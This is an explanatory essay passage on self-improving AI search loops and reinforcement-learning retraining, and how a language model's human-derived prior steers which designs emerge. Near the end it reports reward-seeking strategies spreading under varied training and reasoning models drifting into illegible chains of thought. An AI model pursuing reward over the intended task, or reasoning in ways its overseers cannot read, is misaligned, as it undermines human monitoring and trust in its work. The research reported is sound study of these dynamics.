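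Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Selection therefore acts mainly through the choice of parents. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in that choice is:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 after it has produced nine working children. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so by then the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. The formula gives weak agents and agents with few children a chance of being chosen, but how unusual an agent is doesn't affect its weight.

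After the search had produced 80 new agents, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of multi-language programming exercises, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version that always branched from the best agent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The researchers repeated only the Polyglot experiment, so luck could explain part of these differences.

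The best SWE-bench agent had accumulated six changes, all of which resemble something programmers already do or use:

| Change | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|
| Reject a solution that is empty or alters only test files, and try again | Automatic checks before a team accepts new code |
| View a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file | Any code editor |
| Replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file | Find and replace |
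| Summarise older messages when the conversation gets too long | Meeting notes |
| Write up to three solutions, test them and keep the best | Comparing prototypes |
| Show the model its earlier solutions and their test results | The history attached to a bug report |

The experiment's design made this outcome likely. The starting file tool's description said that it couldn't view or edit part of a file, which came close to describing two of the six changes. The starting code already imported a function for breaking ties between solutions, which the fifth change used. The researchers also told o1 to write each proposal so that a software engineer could implement it.

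The first agent was also deliberately simple, so plenty of familiar improvements were available. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent built by people, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. The run therefore stopped at about the point where it caught up with human designs, before there was much selection pressure to go beyond them.

The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the final one 59.5%. This shows that the changes are useful in general, but we can learn little about steering from it, because the researchers replaced the model that ran the finished agent, not the one that had proposed the changes.

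In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that some low-scoring ancestors were essential to later breakthroughs. The best agent's ancestry includes two drops in score. A loop that rejected every drop would have lost that lineage, so the archive helped the search get past local peaks, even though the designs it reached were familiar.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

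An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good descendants, so *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) estimates an agent's potential from the combined scores of its descendants. The resulting system did better than earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. One of its agents matched the best officially checked human-built agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

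Judging agents by their descendants could protect an unfamiliar design that starts badly, like program Y in Harris's example. But the same language model produces all the descendants, and if it edits familiar code more reliably, familiar designs will be chosen as parents more often. This kind of selection could therefore strengthen the model's bias as easily as weaken it.

### A search that revises its own rules

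In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent change the rules of its search as the search ran. The agent could change how it chose parents, how it varied them, which candidates it kept and what it measured, but not the official score. On each of 21 tasks, it could generate up to 100 candidates, and it revised the rules between 2 and 22 times. It averaged 2,478.6 on ten programming-contest problems, compared with 2,056.3 for EvoX, the strongest competing system, which used the same language model.

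Many of the revisions are standard techniques in evolutionary computing, such as picking parents through small tournaments, combining two parents, and protecting candidates that behave differently from the rest. Others depended more on evidence from the run. In a box-stacking problem, the agent found that large gains from redesign came only from parents smaller than about 27 kilobytes, and that its rule of keeping the highest scorers had been eliminating these smaller programs. It began to take size into account and preserved the best compact program. A person with the same measurements might have made the same change, but the agent was at least doing more than repeating a textbook method.

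Evidence from a run can also make the search more conservative. In another problem, edits of 20 to 140 lines improved on the parent in 24 of 61 attempts, while larger edits did so in only 1 of 11. The agent then favoured the smaller edits, which was sensible but made a leap to a completely different structure less likely.

Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. This is weaker evidence that the revisions helped than it sounds, because the first revision typically came after only four candidates, so nearly the whole run followed it.

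### Giving the model less influence

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks, including which components to use and how to connect them. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how much a language model decided in such a search while keeping the scoring the same, making this one of the more direct tests of the model's influence on the search.

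They represented each network as a tree of modules. A step could change a setting, or swap, insert or delete a module. It could also build a new module from existing ones or repeat a kind of change that had helped before. In most comparisons, the search produced 100 networks, trained each for one pass through a set of photographs, and measured how accurately it classified new photographs. The starting network's accuracy was 24.2%.

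One comparison allowed only swaps. The model always set the new module's numerical details, but the researchers varied who made the other two decisions:

| Where to make the swap | Which module to insert | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | Model picks from 8 random options | 30.0% |
| Model picks from 5 random options | Model picks from 8 random options | 30.1% |
| Random | Model picks from 8 random options | 34.3% |
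| Random | Random | 35.6% |

Random choices did better than the model's own. In the full system, some prompts relied on the model's knowledge, some asked it to go against that knowledge, and some left it very little to decide. Adding prompts of the last kind raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.2%. These prompts slowed the search at first but led to larger gains later, whereas searches planned by the model tended to level off. A proposer with a limited supply of good ideas would produce this pattern. Similarly, a mutation bias in biology loses its advantage as the improvements it favours run out.

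Using a larger language model did not help: the full system reached 41.3% with 4 billion parameters, 40.8% with 8 billion and 40.0% with 32 billion. Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that larger models may remember their training data more faithfully and so have a stronger bias. But the differences are too small to support that, since they describe the search as "highly stochastic and noisy" and give no measure of spread for these comparisons. The gap between 30.0% and 35.6% is more convincing, but it also needs to be replicated.

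The random choices also reflected substantial human influence. Random selection removed the model's preferences among modules, but the search still drew on 1,422 modules that the researchers' program had extracted from four libraries of human-written code. When the full system could use only the starting network's modules and basic ones, it reached 33.2% instead of 40.8%. The networks produced by random selection may combine modules in unusual ways, so their overall structure could be less human-like than their components.

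Selection sometimes removed a popular component. One search started from a network containing attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input against each other. The best network this search found had no attention, which learns slowly and is therefore at a disadvantage when training lasts only one pass. But that network scored only 31.2%, while searches from two networks without attention reached 39.2% and 40.8%. The starting point still mattered after 100 candidates, although a longer search might have closed the gap.

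### What happens without a language model?

When several searches led by a language model reach the same design, the cause could be the model's bias or the problem itself. In a task with sixteen settings for training an image classifier, Li found that two of three runs ended with identical settings. In another task, fine-tuning a small language model, all three runs ended with the same ratio between two settings. A conventional optimiser called TPE, which has no training on human text, reached that ratio too, so the problem probably determined it.

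On the XGBoost task, by contrast, the model-led searches never reached the numerical optimiser's configuration, even when Li ran three copies of the model in parallel and told each to explore a different region. The scores were almost equal, so there was little selection pressure to replace the familiar settings.

Removing the language model can also make the results much worse. In the image task, 60% of the configurations tried by random search failed catastrophically, while none of the model's did. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for recovering the equation of an artificial oscillator from data. Over ten runs, a system without a language model had a typical error of about 10⁻³·⁹⁵. OpenEvolve, which uses one, had a typical error of about 10⁻⁵·⁴, roughly 28 times smaller. Physicists often write equations like the target, so knowledge of human work was an advantage.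 A problem whose best solution is unlike anything people have written would be a harder test for the language model.

### Combining parts of different candidates

A language model normally writes a candidate from beginning to end, with each part depending on what came before. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, argue that this keeps its candidates within a narrow range. If *P*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes a particular solution *y* with *T* steps, then under their assumptions almost every solution it writes satisfies:

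|−log *P*(*y*) − *H*| ≤ ε*T*

Here *H* is the average of −log *P*(*y*), and ε is a small constant. Solutions much less probable than usual almost never appear. Splicing pieces of independently written solutions can produce candidates outside this range.

Recombining a model's solutions weakens its bias against unusual combinations more than its bias against unusual parts. Suppose a model solves a ten-step problem using method A or method B at each step. It is equally likely to start with either, and at each later step it has a 99% chance of keeping its current method. It will write five steps of A followed by five of B only about 0.5% of the time. Joining the first half of one solution to the second half of another produces that sequence about 23% of the time, roughly fifty times as often. But if the model never uses method C, joining its solutions won't produce C either.

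Xu and colleagues added their method to ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary program search, and used GPT-5 to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The average sum over three runs rose from 2.478 to 2.623, but this doesn't show that moving away from familiar designs caused the gain. Pieces of different programs seldom work when spliced directly, so the researchers asked the language model to combine them, which reintroduces its bias. Their method also scores candidates on smaller sub-goals. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, removing the sub-goals reduced performance more than removing recombination.

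### Archives, filters and islands

Yan and colleagues ran more than 200 searches of 1,000 steps and found that the model often proposed ideas similar to those already in its prompt. A search that did not find a good solution early was unlikely to find one later. The bias toward ideas in the prompt comes from the run's history as well as from training, so it could preserve an unfamiliar design as easily as a familiar one.

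Developers use several methods to keep a search varied, and they affect the bias in different ways. When a loop keeps an archive of designs *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the probability that its next proposal is *d′* is:

Q(*d′*) = *p*₁*q*(*d′* | *d*₁) + *p*₂*q*(*d′* | *d*₂) + …

Each *p* is the probability of choosing that design as the parent. An archive changes these probabilities, but not what the model proposes from a given parent. Suppose a useful change has a one-in-a-million chance of arising from the current best design but a 1% chance from an older one. Choosing the older design as the parent a tenth of the time raises the overall chance to about 0.1%, a thousandfold increase. If the chance is one in a million from every design in the archive, using the archive doesn't raise it.

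A novelty filter rejects candidates that resemble earlier ones. In PACEvolve, a language model checks whether each new idea is distinct, and the system records failed ideas to avoid retrying them. If a filter rejects 99% of proposals as repeats, a one-in-a-million change that passes the filter makes up one in 10,000 of the candidates that the loop tests. The model still has to make a million proposals on average to produce that change, but the loop runs far fewer tests. This can save a lot of time, since Yoshimura and colleagues' language model needed about a minute per network, while full training took between 1 and 2.5 hours.

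However, such a filter compares ideas only with earlier ones from the same run, so a search could pass every novelty check while working through a long list of textbook ideas. To push a search away from human designs, the filter would need a collection of human designs to compare against.

Separate subpopulations, often called islands, give unusual designs time to improve before they have to compete with designs from other islands. If each of ten islands independently has a 10% chance of starting down an unusual route, at least one will do so about 65% of the time. But many systems periodically replace the worst islands with copies of the best, which may eliminate an unusual design before it has caught up.

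PACEvolve lets the timing depend on progress instead. For an error that should fall to a target *r*, it measures each improvement as the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

*R* = (old error − new error) / (old error − *r*)

When a running average of *R* falls below a threshold, the island either borrows from another island or returns to an earlier state, usually one from near the start. Going back lets the model make its early choices again, and clearing the recent history from the prompt may help it choose differently, but the same model starting from the same design will often repeat its earlier choice. Islands and backtracking make a rare choice more likely to survive, but only if the model makes that choice in the first place.

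### New results and unfamiliar methods

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, has improved on the best human answers to some mathematical problems. In the circle-packing problem, Xu and colleagues give 2.634 as the best human result and 2.635 as AlphaEvolve's. Ahmed and colleagues list later results of 2.635983 from ShinkaEvolve and 2.635987 from EvoX. These scores don't show whether the programs used methods that people would find unfamiliar, because ordinary numerical optimisation can also produce a new record if it runs for longer or starts from a better place.

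A breakthrough in Organon's attempt at the same problem came from a familiar method, saving the best answer so far. Its programs rebuilt their arrangement of circles each time they ran, and the result depended on how much time they had. After 17 candidates without progress, the agent stored the best arrangement as a list of numbers and continued from there, and the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

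Different systems can also arrive at the same new result. In one problem, the goal is to place 11 points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve and EvoX both matched AlphaEvolve's value to ten decimal places. They probably found equivalent arrangements, in which case the problem determined the answer and the proposer affected only how quickly each system reached it.

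A new mathematical result can come from a familiar method, because a routine search can return an object that nobody would have thought to draw. Judging whether the method is new therefore requires examining the program itself.

### How long would a search have to run?

If the model proposes a particular change once in a thousand attempts, most of these searches were too short to have a good chance of seeing it:

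| Search | Candidates per run | Chance that the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Li's XGBoost searches | about 13 to 33 | 1% to 3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 8% |
| Organon | up to 100 | 10% |
| Architecture search | 100 or 500 | 10% or 39% |
| PACEvolve experiments | 1,000 | 63% |

A change that the model proposes once in a thousand tries would take about 3,000 proposals to have a 95% chance of appearing, and a one-in-a-million change would take about three million. Unfamiliar designs could therefore be missing from these runs because they take longer to appear.

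A search can also look stuck when it isn't. ShinkaEvolve never got above 2.565 in Xu and colleagues' three circle-packing runs with GPT-5. It reached 2.635983 in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, which used a different language model and different settings. So 2.565 was not a permanent limit for that kind of search, although the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the settings made the difference.

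Longer runs alone would not be enough, because many of these experiments never changed the proposer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues varied the archive and the choice of parents but used the same models to propose changes throughout. Li compared different proposers but stopped most searches after two consecutive rounds without improvement, just when a delayed change would have had to appear.

Yoshimura and colleagues came closest to a proper test, since they varied the proposer's influence while keeping the scoring fixed and found a gap that lasted to the end. They could extend the test by swapping the proposers after the model-planned search levelled off. If random choices soon brought the stalled network up to the level of the other search, the model's continuing preferences would have been holding it back, rather than its earlier choices having trapped it. If the network stayed stuck under either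 proposer for thousands of candidates, the early choices would probably have had a lasting effect.

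## What happens when the proposer is retrained on what was selected?

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights, whereas selection in the searches described so far changed only the designs. The model attempts a task, a test scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The adjusted model then makes the next attempts. Selection therefore acts on the learned prior itself, so the prior could move away from its human starting point.

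In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of, say, eight answers to a problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In a simple version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. Training raises the probability of the words in the correct answers and lowers it for the rest. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An approach that the model tries 1% of the time appears in about 8% of such groups, and a one-in-a-million approach appears in about one group out of 125,000. Retraining therefore still depends on which variants the model proposes.

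### The best a penalised model can do

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the text fluent. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the starting model produces output *x*, *q*(*x*) for the new probability and *r*(*x*) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise:

average of *r*(*x*) − λ × average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

Both averages are over the new model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, *r*(*x*) − λ log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) has the same value for every output the model can produce, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one output to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives:

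*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The long-run distribution in population genetics has the same form, with mutation bias in place of the starting model. (A post called *replication dynamics bridge to rl in thermodynamic limit* draws a related connection, between reinforcement learning and the equation biologists use for virus populations.)

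Suppose there are four possible designs. The familiar one has a reward of 0.5, the uncommon one has 0.7, the rare one has 0.9, and the one the model never proposes has 1.0.

| | Familiar | Uncommon | Rare | Never proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0 |
| λ = 0.05 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 0 |
| λ = 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0 |

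As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the best design that the starting model could produce. The fourth design stays at zero whatever its reward, because its starting probability of zero is multiplied by the reward term. Language models give almost every text some probability, so the last column rarely applies. At the optimum, a surprisingly small reduction in λ can also overcome a very low starting probability. For the rare design to become as likely as the familiar one, λ has to fall to about 0.059. If the rare design were a million times rarer still, λ would only have to fall to about 0.019.

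The optimum is hard to reach because training has to find the rare design before it can reinforce it. In principle, a frozen model could produce the same distribution if the loop kept each output with a probability proportional to e^(*r*(*x*)/λ). With λ at 0.02, it would need about a thousand drafts for every one it kept, whereas the retrained model would need only one. Retraining to this optimum therefore reduces the number of drafts needed to get a good design, but it doesn't make new designs possible.

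*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses this equivalence. Other researchers had trained one model to write practice problems that are hard for a second model. Deng and colleagues instead left the problem-writing model frozen, had it rewrite its own problems, and usually kept the rewrites that were harder for the second model. This only approximates the formula, but the second model did about as well at mathematics as with a trained problem-writer, in less than half the time. Their theoretical guarantee is limited to the second model's single answers approaching the accuracy of its initial majority vote, and they note that it doesn't cover answers the initial model could not produce.

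### When several solutions earn the same reward

Two designs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions at the penalised optimum, so if the familiar one was nine times as common, it stays nine times as common. Without the penalty, training can favour the familiar design much more strongly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a model of GRPO in which a checker sometimes makes mistakes. If the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, the probability of wrong answers falls to zero, and the right solution with the highest starting probability ends up with all the probability.

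The reason is that training reinforces a solution each time the model produces it, so it reinforces a common solution more often. In a simple version of such a model, if two solutions have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the same advantage *A*, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate of:

*A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

If one solution starts at 60% and the other at 30%, the first pulls ahead, and the larger its lead, the faster it grows. Equally fit variants in a biological population don't do this, since their proportions change only by chance and mutation. The starting bias steers the outcome here because, under the same reward, a model that started with the two probabilities reversed would end up with the other solution. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour, in which the strategies a model explores first affect which solution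 it learns.

These models treat solutions as separate options. In a real network, the same weights contribute to many solutions, so reinforcing one can also make others more likely. Chance matters too, particularly if the model supplies its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small chat model sixty times on the same questions in the same order, using the model's own ratings of its answers as the reward. Before this training, the model always identified itself correctly as Qwen3.5. Afterward, some versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China, and one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and selection wasn't fixed, because the ratings could change along with the model. Still, starting from the same prior clearly didn't guarantee that the runs would end with the same behavior.

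### Can training find what the starting model never would?

If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should find the same ones with enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems solved in at least one of *k* attempts.

Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set on 30% of attempts, and each problem in the other half on 1%. After training, it solves problems in the first half on 90% of attempts and never solves any in the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 15.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from 96% to 50%.

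In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when given a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

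A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Guessing also can't easily explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

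Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's output as varied as the original's, it still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. According to the penalised formula, the penalty should preserve some of the original variety, but the formula describes an optimum, and a short training run may stop far from it.

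A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved problems that it couldn't solve before. Its new approaches may still have come from human practice, though, because the stronger model had also learned from human text.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues similarly found that a model sometimes reached a previously unseen correct solution after training, but generally lost more correct solutions than it gained. They also found that a model could become less certain of each word, which looks like more exploration, while its final answers became less varied.

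*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Nvidia researchers, is the main evidence on the other side. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and other unfamiliar tasks as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded every time on some tasks that the original model never solved, however many attempts the researchers allowed.

A model that fails at a task 256 times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. But going from that rate to succeeding every time is more than a minor gain in reliability, and for an improvement loop with a limited budget, it is effectively a new ability.

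Nvidia's method also weakened the hold of the original model. From time to time, the researchers replaced the reference model in the penalty with the latest trained version. If each stage reached its optimum, *m* stages would give:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × e^(*m* × *r*(*x*)/λ)

Ten stages with λ at 0.2 would have the same effect as one stage with λ at 0.02, which moved almost all the probability to the rare design in the four-design example. A penalty that seems to keep the model close to its reference can therefore allow a large total change if the reference is updated after each stage.

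### Where the dispute stands

By late 2026 researchers were arguing more about how often and under what conditions training extends a model's reach than about whether it ever can. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines twenty released pairs of original and trained models. In all but one pair, the original model already wrote out long reasoning. The paper divides the gains into finishing within a word limit, answering more reliably and reaching new problems, and its full title summarizes the result as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its original capacity. This is plausible in principle. If an approach succeeds once in a million attempts on a hard problem but once in a hundred on an easier one, training can reinforce it on the easier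 one first.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that reinforcement learning helps with tasks that require combining familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. If so, a retrained proposer could produce designs whose overall structure nobody has used but whose parts are still human-like.

The most informative evidence on rare options comes from a simple game in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), where models choose between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is sometimes better. Training moved decisions towards the better choice in all six combinations of training objective and group size, even though most rewarded games involved the key. When only one in 23 decisions in the original data was a switch to the hammer, nine of ten runs with small groups still learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy.

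When models switched from the key to the hammer too rarely, training strengthened their habit of using the key and left them worse off than without training. The most important difference between runs was whether the model started learning to switch at all. How often a model had tried the hammer at a particular decision hardly predicted whether that decision improved. In one run, a model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had presumably generalised from the other rules, which theories that treat options separately don't allow for.

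This threshold matters because retraining can make a bias that would otherwise only delay a change prevent it from ever appearing, and so steer where self-improvement goes. Suppose a frozen model proposes a useful change once in a thousand attempts on average. If it runs long enough, it will almost certainly propose the change. Now suppose the model is instead retrained on something more familiar after every hundred attempts without the change, and each retraining halves the change's probability. The expected number of appearances is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to only 0.2 however long the loop runs. The chance that the change ever appears is about 18%.

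### Starting without human examples

Go provides a rare comparison between a proposer trained on human work and one that had never seen any. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a neural network with the same structure as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games.

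The imitating network correctly predicted about 54% of professional players' moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught one. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

That comparison mostly shows that self-play works better than imitation. AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of the starting bias because it used a similar learning method but began with human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for forty days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Starting from human play may have put Master at a lasting disadvantage, but Master also used some hand-designed features, and longer training might have closed the gap.

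The difference of five points in predicting professional moves is small. A program that had never seen a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time. It rediscovered standard opening sequences in the corners of the board, and later dropped some of them for variations that people hadn't known. Many human moves were evidently good moves, which selection would have found from any starting point.

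Go is unusually suited to learning without human examples. The rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a player has at most a few hundred legal moves, so even an untrained program can try any of them. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent, so one side wins every game and there is always something to reinforce. But a random sequence of characters is almost never a working program. A coding agent that started without human code would almost always get zero reward and have nothing to learn from, so most self-improvement loops have to begin with a human-trained proposer.

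### Reasoning that stops looking like ordinary language

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but the reward usually depends only on the answer, so the working can change without directly affecting the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The company found in 2025 that the model's working mixed languages and was often hard to read. When it added a reward for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly.

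In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined fourteen reasoning models. Many wrote reasoning that was hard for people and other models to follow, then gave readable answers. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible ones weren't more likely to be right.

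This is a clear departure from human-like text, but its cause is less clear. The odd wording may save effort, or it may have spread because it happened to occur in successful attempts, as a hitchhiking mutation does. In the long-run formula, features that selection ignores keep their original bias. In a neural network, however, changing the weights to improve answers can also alter wording that nobody meant to change. A coding agent's internal habits might also drift during retraining, even if no benchmark rewards the change.

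A model's wording can also be strange when its method is ordinary. For example, it could solve an equation in the usual way but write in a mixture of English, Chinese and invented abbreviations.

### Retraining without a reward

If each model learns only from the previous model's output, with no selection, the chain can instead return to the prior, as it does in iterated learning. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007) for idealised learners who share a prior, pick a rule at random from their updated beliefs, and teach the next learner by example.

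The proof is short. Suppose the teachers' rules already occur in the proportions given by the prior. The examples then occur exactly as often as the learners expected, so on average their updated beliefs equal the prior:

sum over examples of P(rule | examples) × P(examples) = P(rule)

The proportions therefore stay the same, and as long as every rule can lead to every other, a chain that starts with any other proportions approaches these.

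To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose learners give rule A a prior probability of 90% and rule B 10%. Rule A produces one type of example 80% of the time, and rule B produces it 20% of the time. If the first teacher uses B and each learner sees one example, the chance that a learner adopts A is 75% after one generation, 87% after two and 90% after three. More examples per learner slow the return to the prior but don't prevent it. With ten examples each, the chain takes about nine generations to get halfway there.

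Selection changes this, but how much depends on how faithfully each learner copies the last. Suppose that learners who adopt B teach twice as many successors as those who adopt A:

| Examples per learner | Share using A, no selection | Share using A, selection for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 14% |

Learners given one example mostly fall back on the prior, which undoes nearly all of the selection in every generation, but learners given ten copy accurately enough for the effects of selection to build up. Repeatedly retraining the same original model on a few successful designs would be closer to the one-example case. Reinforcement learning is closer to the ten-example case because it usually continues from the latest weights, so each round can add to the last.

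### Which traits spread?

A trait can become more common just by being correlated with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward. In the penalised formula, as the penalty weakens, the average of any trait *z* changes with 1/λ at a rate equal to Cov(*r*, *z*), the covariance between the reward and the trait among the model's current outputs. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which Harris used for self-designing programs. The model therefore moves away from human work if unfamiliar designs tend to get more reward than familiar ones. If familiar designs get more reward because the model writes them with fewer errors, it moves closer to human work, even when an error-free unfamiliar design would be better.

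*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several training systems and models. They focus on misaligned traits, but the framework could also apply to how human-like a model's proposals are. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and pursuing it.

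In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out rare and still become dominant if the training tasks are varied enough. Suppose each of a hundred tasks has its own familiar trick. Success on one task reinforces only that task's trick, but success on any task reinforces a strategy that works on all of them. Variety could therefore help a retrained proposer abandon narrow human habits. The strategy that replaces them might still be a human one. Students, for example, also learn to work out what an examiner wants.

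### Training a model to propose better models

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to a small language model's architecture, optimiser or training objective. An OpenAI model writes the code, and the gain is how much better the small model predicts text.

Testing every proposal would have been too expensive. The researchers estimated that 25,600 tests of a medium-sized case would cost more than $16 million. They therefore had another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, use earlier results to predict each proposal's gains, and used its predictions as rewards. Three times during training, they ran real experiments on proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly and gave it the results. They needed only 200 real experiments in total.

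On tasks held back from training, using models that write text from left to right, the original Qwen's proposals increased prediction error by 0.75% on average. After training, its proposals reduced error by 1.28%, compared with 0.47% for GPT-6 Sol's. Simply fine-tuning Qwen on proposals that had worked made its later proposals considerably worse, increasing error by 2.43%. Lehman and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning on successful edits, but a few dozen successes were evidently not enough here.

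The training changed the learned prior a great deal. One kind of optimiser rose from 7% to 78% of the proposals for the OLMo-3 family of models and fell to zero for the NanoChat family. Real tests supported both changes, since the optimiser helped in 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it and did substantial harm in NanoChat. So the proposer had learned when to suggest the optimiser, which a simple shift in a mutation spectrum could not achieve.

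GPT-6 Sol could also learn to favour harmful changes. It initially overrated a change to how much text a NanoChat model processes before each update. When the researchers gave it no new results, the change grew from about 30% of the NanoChat proposals to 79%, although it made the models worse. In the main run, seven real tests exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%. In another version, the researchers chose the real experiments at random, and a single lucky early result led GPT-6 Sol to favour a change to OLMo-3 that usually did harm. That change then appeared in 53% of the proposals for held-back OLMo-3 tasks.

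Lin and colleagues added a bonus for proposals of a kind uncommon in their group of eight, which counters the tendency of common solutions to take over. But every proposal had to stay within a set of options drawn from a library of known techniques. The proposer could combine them, choose numerical values and invent variants of some settings, but it could not change the training data or replace the whole approach. Even the optimiser that rose from 7% to 78% was a human invention. A proposer's preferences can therefore change almost completely while its designs remain close to human ones.
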